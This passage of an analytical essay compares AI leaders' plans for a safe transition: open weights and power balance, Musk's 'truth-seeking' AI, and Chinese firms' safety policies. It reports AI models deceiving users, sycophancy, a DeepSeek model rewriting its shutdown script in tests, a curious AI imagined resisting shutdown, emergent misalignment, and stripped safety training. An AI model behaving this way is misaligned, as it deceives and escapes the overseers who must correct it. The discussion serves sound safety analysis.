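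But the gang needs only one flaw, while the company has to find them all and get the fixes installed.

| Flaws in the software | Gang's chance if fixes are immediate | Gang's chance if fixes take a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 86% |

Even with unlimited computing power, the company could only reduce the 86% to 63%, because the gang can still find flaws during the month that each fix takes. Such delays are common. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been available for two months.

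Suppose the stronger party is a government trying to break into a newspaper's computers. It finds any given flaw before the newspaper does 100 times out of 101, so a newspaper with 10 flaws has practically no chance of keeping it out. The advantage that lets the police contain a gang also lets a government dominate its citizens. Zuckerberg wants defenders always to have more power and resources than the people they keep in check, but he also wants the balance of power to favour individuals. Giving everyone the model weights can't achieve both, so courts, elections and laws have to control whoever owns the most computers.

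Supporters of open models can reply that the weak can join forces. If a thousand newspapers, each with as little computing power as the first, use the same software and share every fix, together they have ten times the government's computing power and find ten out of eleven flaws before the government does. Open-source software gets much of its security this way. Joining forces works less well when each victim has different systems, or when nobody pays for the search for flaws.

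Zuckerberg also worries about a different hundredfold advantage. He suggests that an AI system improving itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Anyone with such a system and a little over 1% of the world's computing power could then outweigh everyone else combined. He hopes that several companies will reach this stage at about the same time, and wants them to devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. But suppose a company gives 10% of its computers to the self-improving system and 90% to the public, and only the system's share becomes 100 times as efficient. The system would then have more than 90% of the company's effective computing power, so the public would need the improved models almost immediately to keep the larger share.

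### Would billions of assistants check one another?

A balance of power also requires independent actors. If a billion people use one model, their goals may differ, but their assistants all have the same hidden flaws. If the model has learned to deceive its users in certain situations, its copies are likely to do so in the same situations, which would make them unreliable checks on one another. Zuckerberg would like several companies to build models with different values, which would help if the companies' training methods didn't produce the same flaws.

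He doesn't think anyone has to perfect alignment first. He argues that people won't give an assistant their private details unless they trust it, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such assistants, the companies must have solved alignment. This confuses trust with trustworthiness. Users in small trials liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and an AI system skilled enough to mislead people could win their trust in the same way.

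Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the more basic objection that Meta's path ends in "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to arrange a pause and steer developers towards AI tools that people can control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this view, people gain little from each having a superintelligent agent if the agents end up making all the decisions.

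### Amodei's reply

Amodei is less hostile to open weights than the "gatekeeper" label suggests. In his 27 July statement for Anthropic, he agrees with the Nvidia letter that open models widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes its weights. The worst model might be one that its developers train in secret and give only to the army and security services.

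His second fear is misuse and misalignment, and he thinks open weights may add to these risks. But he points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop terrorists or criminals from using them. He wants limits on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests, which would determine whether a particular open model is too dangerous. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

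Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree more sharply about distillation than about open weights. Zuckerberg wants to protect a general right to learn from anything one can observe, and thinks American open models can't lead without it. Amodei thinks large-scale distillation lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. If he is right, any company that sells access to a closed model also gives its rivals some help in building an open one.

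### Computers can be patched

The best recent evidence that open models help defenders comes from the Hugging Face break-in. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its systems. Keeping OpenAI's models closed had not prevented the attack, and Hugging Face needed tools it could use without another company's permission. But this was only one incident, and few criminals have access to models as strong as OpenAI's.

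Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which supports containment because nobody can give defenders that head start after publishing a model's weights. Neither case shows whether attackers or defenders gain more across the whole economy, and the answer probably differs between a large cloud provider, which can update its systems in hours, and a hospital with old equipment.

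Amodei's example of biology is harder to answer, because a vaccine can't be distributed overnight the way a software fix can. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, and he would change his approach if examples of harm began to appear.

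The historical record is less reassuring than he suggests. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. It also tried to spread anthrax in 1993 but killed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. If lack of skill has stopped such groups, AI could remove that obstacle. Changing course after the first harmful example would also be too late to affect models already published.

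### Safeguards on a model anyone can change

In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release and says the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. The training should make casual misuse harder, but a determined user can retrain the model, and Meta itself recommends that developers add their own safeguards.

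A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering did little damage to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method is also unlikely to work as well for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix.

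These results also affect how Amodei's proposed tests should be run on open models. Testing the version a developer publishes shows how well it refuses dangerous requests, which matters little if anyone can remove the refusals. Testers need to find out what the model can do after a skilled attacker has modified it.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's release triggered the Nvidia letter, as the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Google and OpenAI signed later, so Tom's Hardware's observation that no signatory sold a closed frontier model was true only of the first 25 companies.

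Kimi K3 also means that American companies can no longer keep strong AI out of general circulation just by withholding their own weights. They can at most delay its spread. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that on its general index the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, and a UK government institute puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The newest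 figures are from 3 December, when Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures give a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. If the lag is six to seven months, anyone could download a model with the cyber skills of April's Claude Mythos Preview by October or early November. That is enough time to repair the most important software but not to replace every old system that depends on it. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

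The measurements leave out the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are much stronger than their public ones. The companies with the best models are therefore further ahead of everyone else than the published gap. This is the concentration that Zuckerberg warns about, but open weights haven't prevented it, because a company can keep using a stronger model internally after others have caught up with its last public one.

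### What a small lead costs

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an analysis of openness in AI that anticipated much of this dispute. He thought sharing code and research would mostly do good in the short and medium term, and would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits of advanced AI. But it would also shrink the leader's advantage. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead can't. Openness might therefore create a race in which any developer that slows down to make its system safe will lose. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which lets others copy good practice and makes cooperation easier.

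Zuckerberg's own essay is evidence for Bostrom's concern. He says that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and warns that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models get ahead. He proposes giving the government early copies of new models so that it can strengthen critical systems without holding up a release, though he allows for longer delays if American companies extend their lead.

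Even so, Zuckerberg can reply that a long lead is safe only if the leader uses it well. Outsiders can't count on a company or government to use its extra months for safety when it could use them to gain power, and voters and competitors would find it hard to resist a leader that was a year ahead. This risk is the best reason to want several strong developers, but having several doesn't require any of them to publish every model's weights.

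Amodei's best answer is that published weights can't be recalled, whereas too much concentration of power can sometimes be undone. Governments can force a company to share access, license its models or break up, if they act before it becomes too strong for them. Amodei accepts that the benefits of openness outweigh this concern for most models, which give little help to someone planning mass murder. But if a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, spreading power more widely would offer little protection, because other people with the same model would still have to wait for a vaccine.

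## Would an AI built to seek the truth protect people?

Zuckerberg hopes that sharing AI widely will leave people strong enough to check one another. Elon Musk made a similar case when he co-founded OpenAI, but he no longer expects people to stay in charge. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years. He thought people would eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence, and that it was foolish to assume they could control the rest. In his view, developers can only try to give AI values that favor keeping people around.

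Musk chose truth-seeking as the value for his AI. In April 2023 he said he would launch "TruthGPT", and that July he presented his new company, xAI, whose mission is to understand the universe. Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023) reports that xAI planned to make its AI "maximally curious" instead of programming morality into it. Musk objected that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a model taught to be good could easily turn into the opposite.

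### Two separate arguments

Musk's curiosity argument concerns what a superintelligence would want:

1. People won't be able to control AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so its goals will decide their future.
2. Developers can make understanding the universe its main goal.
3. An AI with that goal would learn more from a living humanity than from anything it could gain by destroying it.
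4. Therefore, it would preserve humanity and want to see it develop.

His honesty argument concerns how training can go wrong:

1. Some developers train AI to say approved things that it doesn't believe.
2. This training makes demands on the AI that it can't reconcile.
3. A powerful AI might resolve the conflict by doing something terrible.
4. Therefore, developers should never make an AI lie.

Musk illustrates the honesty argument with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells the story, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from learning what it was, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead.

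Either argument could be right without the other, because a curious AI might lie to people to protect its experiments, and an honest AI might have no interest in people.

### Knowing facts doesn't fix goals

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume observed that statements of fact alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. In 2012 Nick Bostrom made a related claim about AI, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a system could understand human suffering perfectly and still have no goal except making paperclips.

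If Bostrom is right, nobody can count on an AI becoming kind simply by learning enough, so all the protection has to come from its goal. Musk's argument doesn't depend on learning making an AI kind, because he wants to give it a goal. But that goal protects people only if they happen to be useful for understanding the universe.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists also made real discoveries. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whom the Nazis had imprisoned. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but after his release he went back to building missiles for the Nazis, and his technical knowledge had no bearing on how they were used.

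Curiosity is also difficult to train. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* distinguishes wanting the truth as a means to something else from wanting it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. Both motives lead to hard study, so a developer who rewards studying can't tell which one a model has acquired. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring jungles and sending probes to Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because there would be nothing left in it to know.

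Musk admitted to Patel that none of this was certain, but said that trying to give AI such a goal was better than not trying.

### How many people would a curious AI keep?

Musk's strongest argument for the third premise is about diminishing returns. An AI that wiped out humanity would free enough material to build slightly more robots, all much like the ones it already had, but it would lose everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop.

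However, studying more people also brings diminishing returns. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates what share of the population holds an opinion to within about 3 percentage points. A survey of a million narrows that to 0.1, and asking the other eight billion would add almost nothing. An AI could therefore learn what people are like from very few of them. Musk could reply that nobody can learn how a civilisation develops by studying a village. That would be a reason to keep a large population, but not to keep it free or happy. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people, learn the principles, and then run simulations instead.

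Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, and Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are still endangered, and American laboratories ran invasive experiments on them until the 2010s. The laboratories kept chimpanzees because scientists found them very interesting. The experiments ended mainly because people came to think they were wrong or unnecessary, so moral concern protected the animals more than curiosity did.

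Musk's reasoning also creates a danger that he doesn't address. He says an AI must exist to understand the universe. If so, a curious AI has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off, and to deceive them if that helps. Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. If the third premise turns out to be false, nobody will be able to correct Musk's version.

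### False beliefs, lies and guesses

The honesty argument is easier to test, but "untruthful" covers three different failures:

| Failure | What happens | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The model reports what its training led it to treat as true, but it is wrong | Compare its answers with the facts |
| Lie | The model states something that contradicts its own belief | Ask neutrally, ask again under pressure to say something else, and compare |
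| Guess | The model has no reliable answer but gives one anyway | Count how often it answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance |

Musk's warning applies only to lies. A model that learned a political bias from its training data may sincerely report a false belief, and in that case it has no inner conflict to drive it mad. A model also isn't lying when it declines to answer, so HAL could have avoided lying by telling the astronauts that part of the mission was secret.

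There is good evidence that training a model to deceive can have wider effects, which supports Musk's third premise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity. A model trained on the same code didn't do this when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

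Musk's first premise is weaker, because political correctness is probably a minor source of lying. Patel pointed out that most of the training that matters rewards a model for solving problems, which it can appear to do by cheating and claiming success. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket will blow up. But a model can design a rocket that works and still mislead people about how it did so or what else the rocket can do.

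### Why an honest AI would be easier to oversee

The best case for Musk's theory rests on honesty rather than curiosity. Suppose a company has built an AI that has slightly wrong goals but always answers truthfully. Its developers can ask whether it has hidden anything, whether it sabotaged last week's safety research, and whether it would resist retraining, then fix what they find. Honesty would ease the central difficulty in Google DeepMind's plan, which is that people may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are.

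Honesty is also a more modest target than good values, because developers don't have to agree on whose morality is right and can check a model's answers when they already know the truth. But a model can only report the information it has about itself, and it has to stay honest even when lying would serve its goals. Musk wants a "debugger" for those cases that would let engineers trace a mistake or attempted deception to the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on looking inside models. If such a tool worked, it would help with whatever goal a company had chosen, so it gives little reason to choose curiosity.

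### How truthful has Grok been?

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's message. The company promised to publish its prompts and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

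Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X. It said the fault was separate from the underlying model. But Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and complained of deeper problems in the model itself. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that Grok had been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". They conclude that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its developers intend.

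A few words in a prompt are a poor test of what deep training in curiosity might achieve, but the incident is evidence against the idea that a model will tell the truth once developers stop making it polite.

The same week, users found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the prompt to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of the company or its owner. xAI then instructed it not to. The behaviour was probably an accident, but it shows how easily a model can treat its owner's opinions as its own. Later in 2025, Grok praised Musk extravagantly, and he blamed users for manipulating it.

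Scores for lying are no better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines a lie as a knowingly false statement that the model intends people to believe. xAI tests for lies with MASK, 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. The company says that honesty training reduces deception and that Grok 4.1 received this training. Yet The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the deception rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 with extended reasoning and 46% without. Chance could account for about four points, so only the rise to 49% means much. The reasoning version's sycophancy rate rose from 7% to 19%. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9% for dishonesty, well above the limit xAI had just set itself. xAI replied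 that few people would use that model as a general assistant.

Grok has done better at admitting when it doesn't know an answer. gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta* reports that this 2026 model made up an answer only 22% of the time when it didn't know one. That was the best result the testing firm Artificial Analysis had recorded, though newer Google models have since beaten it. Evidently, a model can be good at admitting ignorance and still bad at resisting pressure to lie. Anthropic found that its own Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than Grok 4.20 at avoiding sycophancy and not encouraging users' delusions, but Anthropic is a competitor.

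Newer lying scores are hard to compare with the old ones because xAI now uses a modified version of MASK. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, also has a section on "epistemic bias", which seems close to what Musk means by truth-seeking. The matching chapter in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published a month later, covers only MASK and sycophancy.

In its August 2025 risk policy, xAI (2025) named deception and sycophancy as tendencies that could make it harder to keep control of a superintelligent system. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) listed loss of control and harmful manipulation among the main risks. This reasoning favors honest AI because honesty helps people oversee it, which is in some tension with Musk's belief that people will lose control anyway.

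### What changed after xAI joined SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, then sold shares to the public and bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. It renamed the AI business SpaceXAI and, by October, SpaceXSI. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk still called the new Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", but the company was selling it mainly for coding and other office work. Alexander anticipated this tension in 2023, when he wondered how a maximally curious AI would help in an office. Customers pay for a model that does what they ask, so the market is pushing Grok towards the order-following AI Alexander preferred.

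xAI also faces complaints about how it treats internal critics. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in June by a former engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. He alleges that the company fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns.

In August, Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably escape human control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that it can't matter who builds an uncontrollable AI first. It could matter if the AI keeps the values its builder chose after escaping the builder's control, as Musk argued in February. But the case for SpaceX building it first then depends on whether SpaceX can instil the right values, and Grok's record gives little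 reason to think it can do so better than its rivals.

SpaceX is also helping those rivals. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports that SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and that Musk renamed its AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". Renting computing power to rivals would be strange if it were vital that a truth-seeking AI arrive first.

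### What Musk endorsed in September 2026

Musk has wanted to slow AI down for as long as he has been building it at xAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, and the next month he announced TruthGPT. That summer he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

*Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (Gulf News) reports that when Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, Musk replied "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk added that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common rules for companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but in his reported replies Musk did not commit to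 doing so or to limiting SpaceX's own work.

Nine days later SpaceX released Grok 4.7, its most capable model to date. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX built it on a new base model and trained it for longer on harder tasks than its predecessor. The company also said the model had set records for blocking malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. Most of that training must have happened before Amodei's essay appeared, so the release doesn't show that Musk was insincere. But Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, and SpaceX had more to gain than Anthropic or OpenAI from a slowdown in frontier development, because it was behind them.

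## What do Chinese AI companies say a safe transition requires?

The best-known Chinese developers have said much less about how AI could turn out safely than Musk, who has explained why he thinks his AI would protect people. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are all working on increasingly general AI, but their public statements don't amount to a theory of how its arrival could go well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division an F for existential safety, its category for plans to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. It also gave an F to Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, and didn't grade Moonshot.

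### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with staff and money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, he said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next, so the question for them was how to do it. He also wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, and didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. His concern about monopoly resembles Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power, but Liang was talking about a market rather than the fate of humanity.

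A year later, in the interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He also said DeepSeek would not close its models.

Minutes of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked in late July 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he calls research on general intelligence the "main quest" and gives it nearly all of DeepSeek's resources. He thinks the most important unsolved problem is getting models to keep learning, and he admits that his team doesn't yet know how. Once AI research runs on "self-iteration", he expects the resulting systems to work out robotics by themselves. Self-iteration is close to the recursive self-improvement that alarms Amodei, but the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting.

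The omission doesn't prove that Liang is unconcerned about safety, because the investors had come to ask about money, and their most common subject was whether DeepSeek could train on Chinese chips. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Liang and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have both recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment in public. But the four hours of talk about strategy are better evidence of Liang's priorities than those remarks.

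DeepSeek's bluntest public warning was about unemployment, not AI escaping control. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to start taking some jobs within 5 to 10 years and thought it might do the rest of human work within 10 to 20. He wanted technology companies to act as society's defenders when that happened.

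DeepSeek's researchers have written about misuse in more detail. In September 2025, Nature published their paper on R1, the reasoning model that had made the company famous that January. They warned that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning made such instructions more workable, and that anyone could retrain the public weights to weaken its safeguards. They rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 was safer with the risk-control system that screens conversations on DeepSeek's own service, but people who download the model get only moderate safety unless they add a system of their own.

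A test in November 2026 found a similar gap. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, checked whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure matters more for open weights, because the guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the weights.

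On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company will now approve online service and open-weight release separately, so it may offer a model on its servers but judge the weights unsafe to publish. It will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, which it says speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

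Comparing a model with those already available makes sense, because publishing it adds little danger if criminals can already download an equally good one. But if a company relied on this comparison alone, its standard would loosen as better models came out. Suppose developers take turns publishing models, each 5% more capable than the best one available, and each passes because 5% is a small step. After 14 releases, the best open model is almost twice as capable as at the start, though nobody approved an increase that large. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this. The DeepSeek policy refers to red lines that Concordia AI and a Shanghai laboratory have drawn up, and these could serve as that limit.

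The policy partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's July complaint that DeepSeek had no published framework. It is too new for anyone to know whether the separate approval requirement will ever stop a release.

### Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, in 2019. The company says it aims to teach machines to think like humans. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first to sign the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. Their safety frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

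AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu in its 2026 review, more than a year after the deadline. Its reviewers found some safety research built into Zhipu's products, arrangements for responding to incidents, and some protection against dangers from models used internally. They scored the company slightly above xAI, which had published a framework. However, they attributed much of this rating to Chinese regulation, and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

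Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The risk section of a listing document has to warn investors about threats to the business, which for Zhipu included the US trade blacklist it had been on for a year. That makes the section a poor guide to what a company's leaders think about harm to people other than shareholders.

Zhipu's conduct since then is more informative. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Chinese developers compete fiercely for users, so if Zhipu held back the full model for safety reasons, it gave up more by doing so than by signing in Seoul.

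### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, describes its mission as seeking the optimal conversion from energy to intelligence. This engineering goal doesn't cover what the intelligence should do or who should control it. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 three months earlier, so the curbs came too late to affect copies that people had already downloaded.

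Alibaba has the most explicit vision of superintelligence. In a September 2025 speech, its chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), said that AGI now looked certain and was only a starting point. He described three stages: AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Unlike Amodei and Altman, who treat self-improvement as a reason to slow down, Wu treated it as a stage to reach. Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years and to make its Qwen models the Android of the AI era.

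Alibaba's safety work focuses on current models. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with two layers of protection, one run by the Qwen team and the other by Alibaba's security staff. It also credits Alibaba with telling the public more than its Chinese peers do about its models' tendency to misbehave. In 2025 Alibaba also published Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. These tools help a business run a chatbot safely, but they don't show what Alibaba would do if a model in Wu's third stage started pursuing the wrong goals.

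### What Chinese law leaves companies to declare

The safety frameworks that American AI companies publish often fill a gap in the law. That gap is smaller in China, where companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow binding rules on content since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

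For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires developers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Few American companies have published targets this exact, but Chinese developers report their results to officials and have little reason to publicize them.

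This may explain why only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch, according to Antipov's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article about Chinese AI. Many of the others may have been tested privately. A company that announced its own red lines would also be implying that the state had left something out, which is riskier in China than in the United States.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a Chinese AI industry preoccupied with American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. Many Chinese experts think their country already regulates AI more thoroughly than the United States does, and ask why Americans should lead the discussion of safety.

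The law is a poor explanation for the companies' silence about losing control of AI, though it explains their silence about harmful content well. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a comparison by CAICT, a state-backed research institute, which found that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A model could pass every test question about subversion and still sabotage the people overseeing it. The 2023 rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company uses internally.

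CAICT has also tested Chinese models for more technical dangers. In July 2025 it published results for 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated nine of them as medium risk and four as lower risk. However, CAICT has kept most of its results anonymous, so customers can't use them to reward the safer company and start a race to the top.

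The state has begun to pay more attention to loss of control. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that the main standards body for AI set up a safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. That month Concordia also covered the third version of the standards body's safety governance framework. Chinese academics are working on AI safety too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia database in which Chinese output on the subject grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. If this work becomes binding standards, Chinese companies will have to deal with loss of control even if their founders don't mention it.

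### Promises the industry made together

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu and Huawei, signed AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were making similar promises.

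China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls this an imagined convergence. The Chinese word in the pledge, 安全, means both safety and security, and officials use it for everything from political stability to data leaks. A company can therefore promise 安全 without considering misaligned AI. The pledge also lacked the most demanding Seoul commitment, to stop if a risk becomes intolerable. DeepSeek didn't sign when the alliance organised a second round in 2025 that gave frontier risks more attention.

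The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines that no model may cross. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring, while one past it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developers must suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models. None had crossed a red line, and none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most had reached it for persuading and manipulating people.

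This framework was voluntary, and for more than a year none of the best-known companies visibly adopted it. DeepSeek used the framework's red lines in December 2026, which suggests that a voluntary standard can spread in China much as safety frameworks did in the United States.

### Why do they give their models away?

Chinese developers have published the weights of some of the world's strongest models, including Kimi K3. Outsiders explain this in three ways: the companies think openness makes AI safer, they need users and talent while they are short of chips, or they are carrying out national policy.

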